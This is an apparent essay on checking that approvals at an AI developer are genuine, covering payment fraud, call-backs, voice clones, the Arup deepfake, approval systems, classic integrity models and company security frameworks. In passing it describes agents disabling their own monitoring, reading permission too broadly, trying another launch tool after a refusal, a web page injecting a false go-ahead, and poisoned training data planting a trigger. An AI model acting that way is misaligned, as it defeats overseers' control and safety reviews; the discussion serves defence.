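The best figures on forged instructions come from business email compromise, in which a criminal imitates or takes over a business email account, usually to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only 135 of the complaints mentioned AI. Victims often can't tell whether AI helped write an email, so it was probably used in more cases, but criminals were already stealing large sums this way before they had AI.

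The evidence on call-backs is much weaker. The Association for Financial Professionals surveyed 465 finance staff and reports that 94% of their organisations check transfer requests by phoning the payee on a number from official records (AFP, 2026). Of the eight precautions in the survey, this one got the most "very effective" ratings, at 63%, compared with 52% for sign-off by senior managers. But respondents were rating their own precautions, and the survey didn't compare losses at companies that call back with losses at companies that don't. Companies also can't count frauds they never discovered.

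A developer would also face somewhat different attackers. A payment fraudster usually works from outside the company and wants money, while an agent inside it may already have read the staff directory, the lead's calendar and the approval rules.

### Calling back on a known number

To call back, the engineer looks up the lead's number in a directory that the sender of the message couldn't have changed. He phones her and asks what she has approved, rather than "Did you approve run 41?", because a busy person may just say yes to that. If somebody is misusing only her chat account, the call will expose them.

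The usual mistake is to call the number in the suspicious message. In one case from the AFP survey, staff received new bank details in an email, supposedly from a client, and called the number in that email to confirm them. The company kept its money only because its system failed to update the details and a later payment bounced. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) recommends using only contact details that the company confirmed and stored beforehand.

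An incoming call doesn't count as a call-back, because the caller may be an impostor. Hurley (2026) reports that an insurer with more than 4,000 cyber claims in 2025 saw fraudsters phone victims while posing as bank employees. If an engineer gets a call about a run from someone who sounds like his lead, he should hang up and dial her number himself.

An employee can't rely on a colleague's voice to confirm a message. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was an AI copy of that speaker, the median listener answered "same person" in 83% of trials. The median was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two people with similar voices. Training may help a little. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study with 1,768 participants,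 found that people improved with practice, but self-rated experts did only about four percentage points better than everyone else.

A cloned voice is much less useful against a proper call-back, because the forger has to receive the call as well as sound like the lead. An agent could still receive the call if the lead's "phone" is an app on a laptop that the agent controls. A criminal could receive it by persuading the phone company to move her number to another SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about this kind of fraud in 2025.

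### The Arup video call

Whether a video call is stronger confirmation than a phone call depends on who set it up. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The sender invited him to a video conference. He put aside his initial suspicions and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024). Police said the fraudsters had used publicly available video and audio to impersonate everyone else on the call, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported.

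The fraudsters controlled both the original message and the call, so the call could not verify the message. They had also recorded the video in advance. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, they never interacted with the employee during the meeting, ended it on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. Asking the "finance chief" an unexpected question would probably have exposed them.

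Hong Kong's police suggest asking questions of that kind and asking the other person to turn their head. Such tests work against a recording, but a fake that responds live might pass them. Contacting headquarters independently would have been a better test. Dezeen reports that the employee eventually discovered the fraud this way, but only after he had sent the money.

### Meeting in person

If the engineer asks the lead in person, an attacker can't use a stolen account or cloned voice to impersonate her. This is the strongest check on who is giving the approval, but it doesn't work if she is in another country, and a new engineer might not know what she looks like. It also leaves no record, so they should both sign a short note afterwards for an auditor.

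In-person meetings probably make sense for only a handful of decisions, such as releasing a new model or changing who may approve runs. The lead and the engineer could also use one to agree on a passcode for later calls, a method that 42% of organisations in the AFP survey use for wire transfers. They would have to keep the passcode out of chat, email and any notes that agents can read, and replace it if an AI notetaker transcribed a call in which they used it.

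### Approval by two people

Requiring a second approver protects against a stolen account, a disloyal employee and some honest mistakes, such as the lead confusing two reviews. How much it helps depends on whether the second person really checks.

Suppose each approver would wrongly accept one false request in ten. If they judge independently, both will accept 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of false requests. But if the second approver simply copies the first half the time, the figure is

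0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%.

That is still better than having one approver, but it loses half of the benefit.

The same false evidence can also fool every approver. Another respondent to the AFP survey described a scammer who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "with all approval steps". More approvers might not have helped, since the invoices came from the supplier's real address.

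*Synthetic Trust Attacks* recommends that both approvers verify the request separately through other channels, because deceiving two people at once is much harder than deceiving one. The advice is good, but this reason is weaker against AI agents, which can hold two conversations at once for little extra money. The developer would get more protection by giving the approvers different things to check. One could phone the lead while the other opened the safety review and looked for missing tests.

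### An approval system instead of a chat reply

With a dedicated approval system, the engineer submits a request. The lead opens it on a separate page, reads what it would do and approves it with her hardware key. A forged "go ahead" in Slack then has no effect unless it persuades someone to bypass the system.

The main weakness of confirmation is that people may approve requests out of habit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents how they handled permission prompts. Only three read them carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. The sample was very small, and the prompts mostly concerned routine work. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, so a long history of approvals may be weak evidence that anyone read the requests.

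Even a careful reader can't judge a request if the approval prompt leaves out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that uninformative approvals contributed to 31 of them. The prompts showed a command but not its effects, so a user could approve a routine-looking line that ran a script containing almost anything. "Approve job 7f3a?" would be a similarly bad prompt for a training run. A better one would show the lead that the run will use 40% of the company's chips for three weeks and that two of its nine safety tests have no result.

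The developer could measure the habit by occasionally sending the lead a request she should refuse, as companies send fake phishing emails to their staff. If she approved it, the system would block the action and tell her. This would be more useful than asking her whether she reads the requests, though too many tests would add to the fatigue.

An approval system also concentrates risk. Anyone who can edit its list of approvers can approve whatever they like, so changes to the system need at least as much protection as the largest training run.

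### Real warnings that people don't believe

Suspicion can also do harm when it leads people to dismiss a true message. In September 2022, an intruder used an Uber employee's hijacked Slack account to tell staff, "I announce I am a hacker and Uber has suffered a data breach." BusinessLIVE (2022), citing the New York Times, reports that Uber then took Slack offline. Futurism reports that many employees reacted with emojis that suggested they thought it was a prank, and that one asked colleagues to post fewer memes while the IT staff dealt with the breach. Malwarebytes adds that people soon realised the claims were serious.

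The account's owner hadn't written the message, but its warning was true. A perfect check on authorship would have marked it as an impersonation, and a careless reader might then have ignored it. If the lead's account posts that someone has stolen a model, the security team should investigate whether or not she wrote it, especially since a message she didn't write would itself be evidence of a break-in.

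Uber's case also shows that a company may lose its chat system just when it most needs to confirm instructions. A developer that planned to confirm emergency messages over Slack would need a backup, such as printed phone numbers and a place to meet.

### Permission to do what, and until when

A genuine message can still do harm if its reader takes it to permit more than the sender meant. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Verifying the sender would not prevent such a mistake, because the instruction could be authentic.

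"The review is done, you can start the run" sets no limits. An agent might restart the run after a crash with different settings, or switch off a monitor that was slowing it down. The lead could approve this instead:

> I approve one start of run 41 with settings file 7, on up to 5,000 chips for 21 days. This does not cover any change to monitoring or access. It expires at 18:00 on Friday 11 December 2026.

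The launch system can enforce these limits, but they won't cover every side effect, so the company also needs a general rule that anything not explicitly approved remains forbidden. Access controls would have to enforce much of that rule. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to do without exceeding their permissions. If the agent that launches runs can't change the monitoring, its interpretation of the lead's message matters less.

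An expiry date guards against changes after the approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. If an evaluator discovers a problem with the model the following week, nobody should be able to use the old approval to start the run. An expiry date ends the approval even if the lead's withdrawal never arrives.

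If approvals are very narrow, the lead would have to give more of them and might stop reading them. She could reasonably approve a series of small experiments at once, with a limit on their total cost and an expiry date for the permission. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a similar compromise, in which every "Always Allow" applied only within a stated boundary. Participants granted lasting permission more often than with ordinary prompts, but each grant covered less.

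Anyone who refuses a request should also state what the refusal covers. Agents often look for another way to finish a task after someone denies them permission, so an agent told "no" about one launch tool might try a second. If the lead means that nobody may start run 41 by any route until the missing tests are finished, she should write that, and the launch system should block the run until she approves it.

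## Why security programmes put secrecy before integrity

Finance departments have used call-backs and second approvers for decades. In their public security plans, AI developers write less about such checks than about preventing theft of model weights. This is partly because the US military, which paid for much of the early research on computer security, mainly wanted to keep secrets.

### Three sets of rules

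David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out the best-known military rules in 1973 at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that did research for the US Air Force. Their model gives every file and every running program a level, such as "unclassified" or "secret", and has two main rules:

- A program may not read anything above its own level.
- A program may not write anything to a level below its own.

The second rule guards against malicious software. An officer with access to secret files might run a program with hidden code that copies the files to where a spy can read them. If the program can't write to a lower level, the copy never reaches the spy, even if the officer notices nothing.

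Neither rule keeps out false information. In the basic model, an unclassified program may even add text to a secret file, because doing so reveals nothing.

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules in 1977. His levels represent trustworthiness rather than secrecy. A program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy, so a rumour can't get into an official record.

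In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about spies. They proposed that staff change important records only through approved procedures, and that nobody be able to complete every step of a transaction alone. For example, a clerk who orders goods shouldn't also confirm that they arrived and pay for them.

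Suppose an agent at the imaginary developer reads public web pages for research and also posts in a restricted channel where engineers wait for approval to proceed. One page contains a hidden instruction to announce that the review is done.

| Rules | Can the agent read the page and then post the go-ahead? |
|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula | Yes. It has read something less secret and written to somewhere more secret, which the rules allow. |
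| Biba | No. It may read the page or post in the channel, but not both. |
| Clark-Wilson | Yes, but the post starts nothing. A run starts only through the approved procedure, and whoever requests it can't also approve it. |

Biba's rules would stop the false message but would also make the agent much less useful. He described a more flexible version, in which a program may read anything but its level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read:

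new level = min(old level, level of the text).

Suppose web pages are at level 1, staff chat is at level 2 and the launch channel is at level 3. An agent that starts at level 3 falls to level 2 when it reads a chat message and to level 1 when it opens a web page. It then can't post in the launch channel until somebody restarts it with an empty memory. Most agents would probably reach level 1 within minutes, much as nearly everything ends up with the origin label "web".

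Combining the two models is even harder. Bell-LaPadula forbids reading up and writing down, while Biba forbids reading down and writing up. If a company's most secret files are also its most trusted, a program that follows both models can read and write only at its own level.

Windows has used part of Biba's idea since Vista. By default, a program at a low integrity level, such as the part of a browser that displays web pages, can't change files at a higher one. But an agent that runs on the research lead's laptop with her permissions would normally have the same level as her chat app, so this rule wouldn't stop it from posting as her.

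These rules also can't operate inside an AI model. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security, explains that a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text as one sequence of tokens, with no mechanism for giving some tokens more authority than others. The company therefore has to either treat the whole agent as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text it has read, or put the check outside the agent. A launch tool that verifies the lead's signed approval is an outside check, close to what Clark and Wilson intended.

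The essay argues that an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure. That seems too pessimistic when only one action is secured, because the launch tool would slow down a few training runs a week without affecting the agent's other work.

### How model weights became the main concern

An AI developer's most valuable secret is a file. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, train away its safeguards and keep it for good. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which described 38 ways to attack the weights. It also set out five security levels, defined by the strongest attacker a company could probably keep out:

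1. amateurs
2. professionals looking for easy targets
3. organised crime groups and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' highest-priority operations

Many measures that raise a company's level, such as hardware keys for logging in, also make forgery harder. But the levels describe how hard the weights are to steal, and a company could reach a high level while its engineers still accepted approvals in chat without checking who wrote them.

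Some defences against theft have no effect on forgery. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems, according to *Defending against model weight exfiltration* by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and a company let out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to remove them. The same limit would not stop a forged message as short as the lead's nine-word go-ahead, which takes up 42 bytes.

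Anthropic's earlier plans had the same emphasis. The web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, still lists 17 kinds of security measure that the company planned in October 2024. Four mention model weights, and one of those involves planting fake weights to catch intruders. To access the real weights, an employee would have to respond to a prompt from a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval, which is almost exactly the protection that the lead's go-ahead needs.

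As well as secrecy measures, the list included Anthropic's plans to require provenance records for software packages and to let only approved programs run on staff computers. But an earlier version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined the purpose of Anthropic's security standards as protecting AI models, "particularly their weights and associated systems", from unauthorised access, theft or compromise.

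### What the current frameworks cover

Tampering is more prominent in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic sets four thresholds for what AI systems can do or how people use them, and recommends industry-wide measures for each. It mentions theft of weights at three thresholds and unauthorised modification of models at two. For those two, it suggests security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations if other developers don't.

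Anthropic warns that AI systems working inside AI companies could manipulate "the evidence used to assess their safety". For the most advanced systems, it recommends that analysts consider whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence. A forged message that blamed an alarming test result on a bug would be manipulation of this kind, although Anthropic doesn't give that example.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk reports, and the officer also approves certain decisions about developing and releasing models. Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy how an engineer who receives such an approval would verify that the officer gave it.

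Anthropic does set rules for one kind of staff message, a report that the company may be breaking the policy. Employees can send these reports anonymously, which is sensible because someone who fears retaliation may have a true warning to give. But the recipients may not know whether a colleague or an agent wrote the report, so they have to investigate the claim itself.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models". By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Those records could include approvals, but the public version of the roadmap doesn't give that much detail.

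Anthropic has begun signing what its models write. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says the company wanted a way to tie a model's output to a particular set of weights, because a sophisticated attacker might secretly modify a model after training. By October 2026, it had a working prototype and was signing all its internal token traffic. The signing had caught one fault, which Anthropic calls benign and extremely rare. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) points out that this kind of check could also help an outside auditor find out whether the model in use is the one that evaluators tested.

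Anthropic has therefore committed publicly to verifying which model produced a piece of text, but not which employee did. Signed model outputs could still help show whether an employee wrote a message. If somebody disputed the lead's go-ahead, an investigator might search the signed outputs for those nine words and find that an agent had produced them a second before they appeared in the channel. The company would have to keep the outputs long enough, and Anthropic hasn't described using them this way.

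The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties its security recommendations to RAND's levels and focuses mainly on stolen weights. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for layered defences, restricted access, a secure software supply chain and independent audits for OpenAI's more capable models. Both versions are more than a year old, so they are a weaker guide to current practice than Anthropic's documents.

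### Schneier's case for integrity

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 1998 paper on secure logs, has become the best-known advocate of paying more attention to integrity. *The Age of Integrity*, published on his blog Schneier on Security in June 2025, describes most attacks on AI systems as attacks on integrity, including prompt injection and stickers on road signs that fool self-driving cars.

Schneier expanded on this at the RSA security conference in March 2026. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that he divided the web's development into three periods. The first was about availability, because everyone was hurrying to put things online. The present one is about confidentiality and brought encryption and privacy controls. The next will depend on integrity, because AI agents will act on whatever data they receive. His proposed remedies include authenticating sources and strictly separating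 content from commands, both of which would help an agent waiting for the lead's approval.

This history is slightly oversimplified, because engineers have worked on protecting data from alteration for as long as they have worked on hiding it. Schneier credits authenticated encryption with protecting confidentiality, but the "authenticated" part is an integrity check that detects changes to the message. He himself counts checksums, hashes and digital signatures as integrity measures, and SC Media notes that many such methods go back to the 1960s and 1970s.

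His definition of integrity also covers honest mistakes. He counts the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which disabled Windows computers around the world, as an integrity failure with no attacker. Under such a broad definition, almost any computer failure can serve as evidence that integrity is neglected. In a comment on the essay, a reader called Clive Robinson objected that false data still has integrity if it arrives unchanged. That narrower definition would exclude most forged go-aheads.

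Schneier's other example from the talk was the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which SC Media wrongly attributes to update files that nobody had checked for malicious changes. The attackers inserted their code before SolarWinds signed the update, so customers who checked the signature would have found it valid. Similarly, if an agent posts a message from the lead's account, checking which account sent it won't reveal that the lead didn't write it.

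### Why forgery gets less attention

Stolen weights have an obvious owner and a cost that executives can estimate. In its report on tampering with AI models, the think tank IAPS doesn't regard criminals as a leading threat, because they would make more money by stealing weights or committing ordinary fraud. Companies can also count the money they lose to forged payment requests, which may help explain why most of those in the AFP survey call the payee back. A forged message that withdraws a safety warning doesn't produce a loss in the accounts, and the people it harms may not work for the company.

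Integrity failures may also be harder to notice. Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote the IAPS report, cites Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. He suggests that the most successful sabotage is the kind nobody hears about. This is plausible but hard to test, because we would also see few known cases if sabotage were rare. Theft can be just as hard to notice, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

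The best evidence would come from companies that started checking and counted what they found. Anthropic's signing of token traffic is a small example, and it turned up one harmless fault. That is mildly reassuring about tampering with model outputs, but it is almost no evidence about messages between staff. Banerjee also suspects that some developers move so fast that they skip checks they already have the data to run.

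Security staff have often pictured the attacker as an outsider. According to the change log on its policy page, Anthropic changed a footnote in May 2025 so that the security standard for its most capable models no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. If the people who write a standard assume that everyone inside is honest, or at least unsophisticated, verifying colleagues' messages will seem unnecessary to them.

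That assumption is weakening. Anthropic's 2026 recommendations for the most advanced systems cover malicious insiders with the highest access, including the company's chief executive. IAPS lists misaligned AI agents as a threat alongside states, insiders and terrorists, although it considers states the most likely to attack.

A fourth explanation is that no department is responsible for message integrity. IT runs the email and chat systems, the research infrastructure team runs the tool that launches training, and human resources decides what happens to an employee accused over a message. Each could reasonably believe that verifying the lead's go-ahead was another department's job. This fits how companies usually work, but there is little published evidence for it. The closest is a remark in Anthropic's roadmap that many of the company's safety goals require departments to coordinate across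 reporting lines.

Security programmes probably also put secrecy first because integrity is harder to protect. Schneier, in *Integrity in a World of AI*, calls integrity the "most elusive" of the three security properties. An IT department can encrypt every message without knowing what they are about. But to decide whether an approval is valid, a system needs a record of who the lead is, which runs she may approve, and whether she changed jobs last week, and somebody has to keep that record up to date.

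### How much has really been overlooked

IAPS argues that RAND's framework for protecting AI systems from theft has no equivalent for tampering, and it tries to start one. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes a model serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from giving a model a political slant to planting a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. In future, it could also produce a model that secretly schemes for the attacker in every situation.

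The main route is poisoned training data, and IAPS uses a calculation to show why filters struggle to stop it. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens in total, were enough to plant a trigger. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker needs to supply

287,500 / (1 − 0.999) = 287.5 million tokens.

That is still less than 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. IAPS therefore also wants developers to record where their data came from and what they did to it. Detectors of AI-written messages have a similar weakness.

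IAPS opens its report with a scenario in which spies trick employees of an AI company into giving up their credentials. Its proposals for securing the company's infrastructure concentrate on weights, training data and the filters that clean the data. It also recommends that several people authorise the release of a model and that logs record who approved it. But somebody could use one of the stolen credentials to forge an approval, and the logs would then attribute it to a person who never gave it.

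RAND has also published advice on integrity between the parts of an AI system. *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends that a model, its tools and its retriever (the component that looks up documents for it) verify one another's identity, keep audit logs and make sure that nobody alters messages in transit. Much of the advice points to commercial products and draws on vendors' own articles, so it is closer to a list of products than a tested design.

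An agent that followed this advice could be confident that the go-ahead it fetched from Slack had come from Slack unaltered, but not that the lead had written it.

Published plans and advice already cover most of what somebody could tamper with at an AI developer, so the claim that security programmes have overlooked integrity is too broad.

| What somebody could falsify | Published plan or advice |
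|---|---|
| Model weights | Signed checkpoints and regular comparison with a reference hash (IAPS) |
| Training data | Storage that prevents later changes, and approval by several people (IAPS) |
| Programs | Provenance records for software packages (Anthropic, 2024) |
| Model outputs | Signing of internal token traffic (Anthropic, 2026) |
| Traffic between an agent and its tools | Authentication of both ends (RAND) |
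| A request for access to model weights | Hardware prompt and another employee's approval (Anthropic, 2024) |
| Other messages between staff | None found |

The last row is a narrow gap, covering messages that people write, or appear to write, when software doesn't already require a formal approval. The wider security field has worked on this problem, as DMARC, S/MIME and two decades of usability tests show, but that work seems unconnected to developers' plans for preventing catastrophic risks.

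The table is based on six documents: Anthropic's current policy, current roadmap, archive of earlier goals and 2024 plans, the IAPS report, and RAND's advice. It doesn't include OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's current frameworks, so the last row is not a finding about those two companies.

A lack of public detail about how Anthropic verifies internal messages doesn't prove that it has no such checks. The company removes details from its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, though full-time employees can read the complete version. A description of how staff verify approvals would be very useful to a forger. Anthropic may also regard email and chat security as routine IT that doesn't belong in a policy on catastrophic risk, although its 2024 list of security measures was detailed enough to include sweeping its offices for hidden listening devices. Outsiders can check one small part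 of its email security, because every company's DMARC record is public.

### When secrecy makes forgery easier

Putting theft prevention first can be reasonable, because a developer can stop a training run that began with a forged approval but can't recall stolen weights. Hardware keys and tight access controls also protect against both theft and forgery.

But some secrecy measures make false messages harder to catch. Anthropic and IAPS both recommend compartmentalisation, letting employees see only what they need for their work. IAPS admits that this lowers productivity and concentrates power among the few people who know how the whole system works. Compartmentalisation also removes a check on the lead's go-ahead. If an engineer can't open the safety review, he can't see that two tests are missing and has only her message to go on.

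The company could avoid much of this conflict by sharing the status of a review without its contents. The engineer needs a page that lists run 41 as "two tests missing" and that only the review team can change. The page can leave out what the tests found, for instance, about the model's ability to help build weapons.
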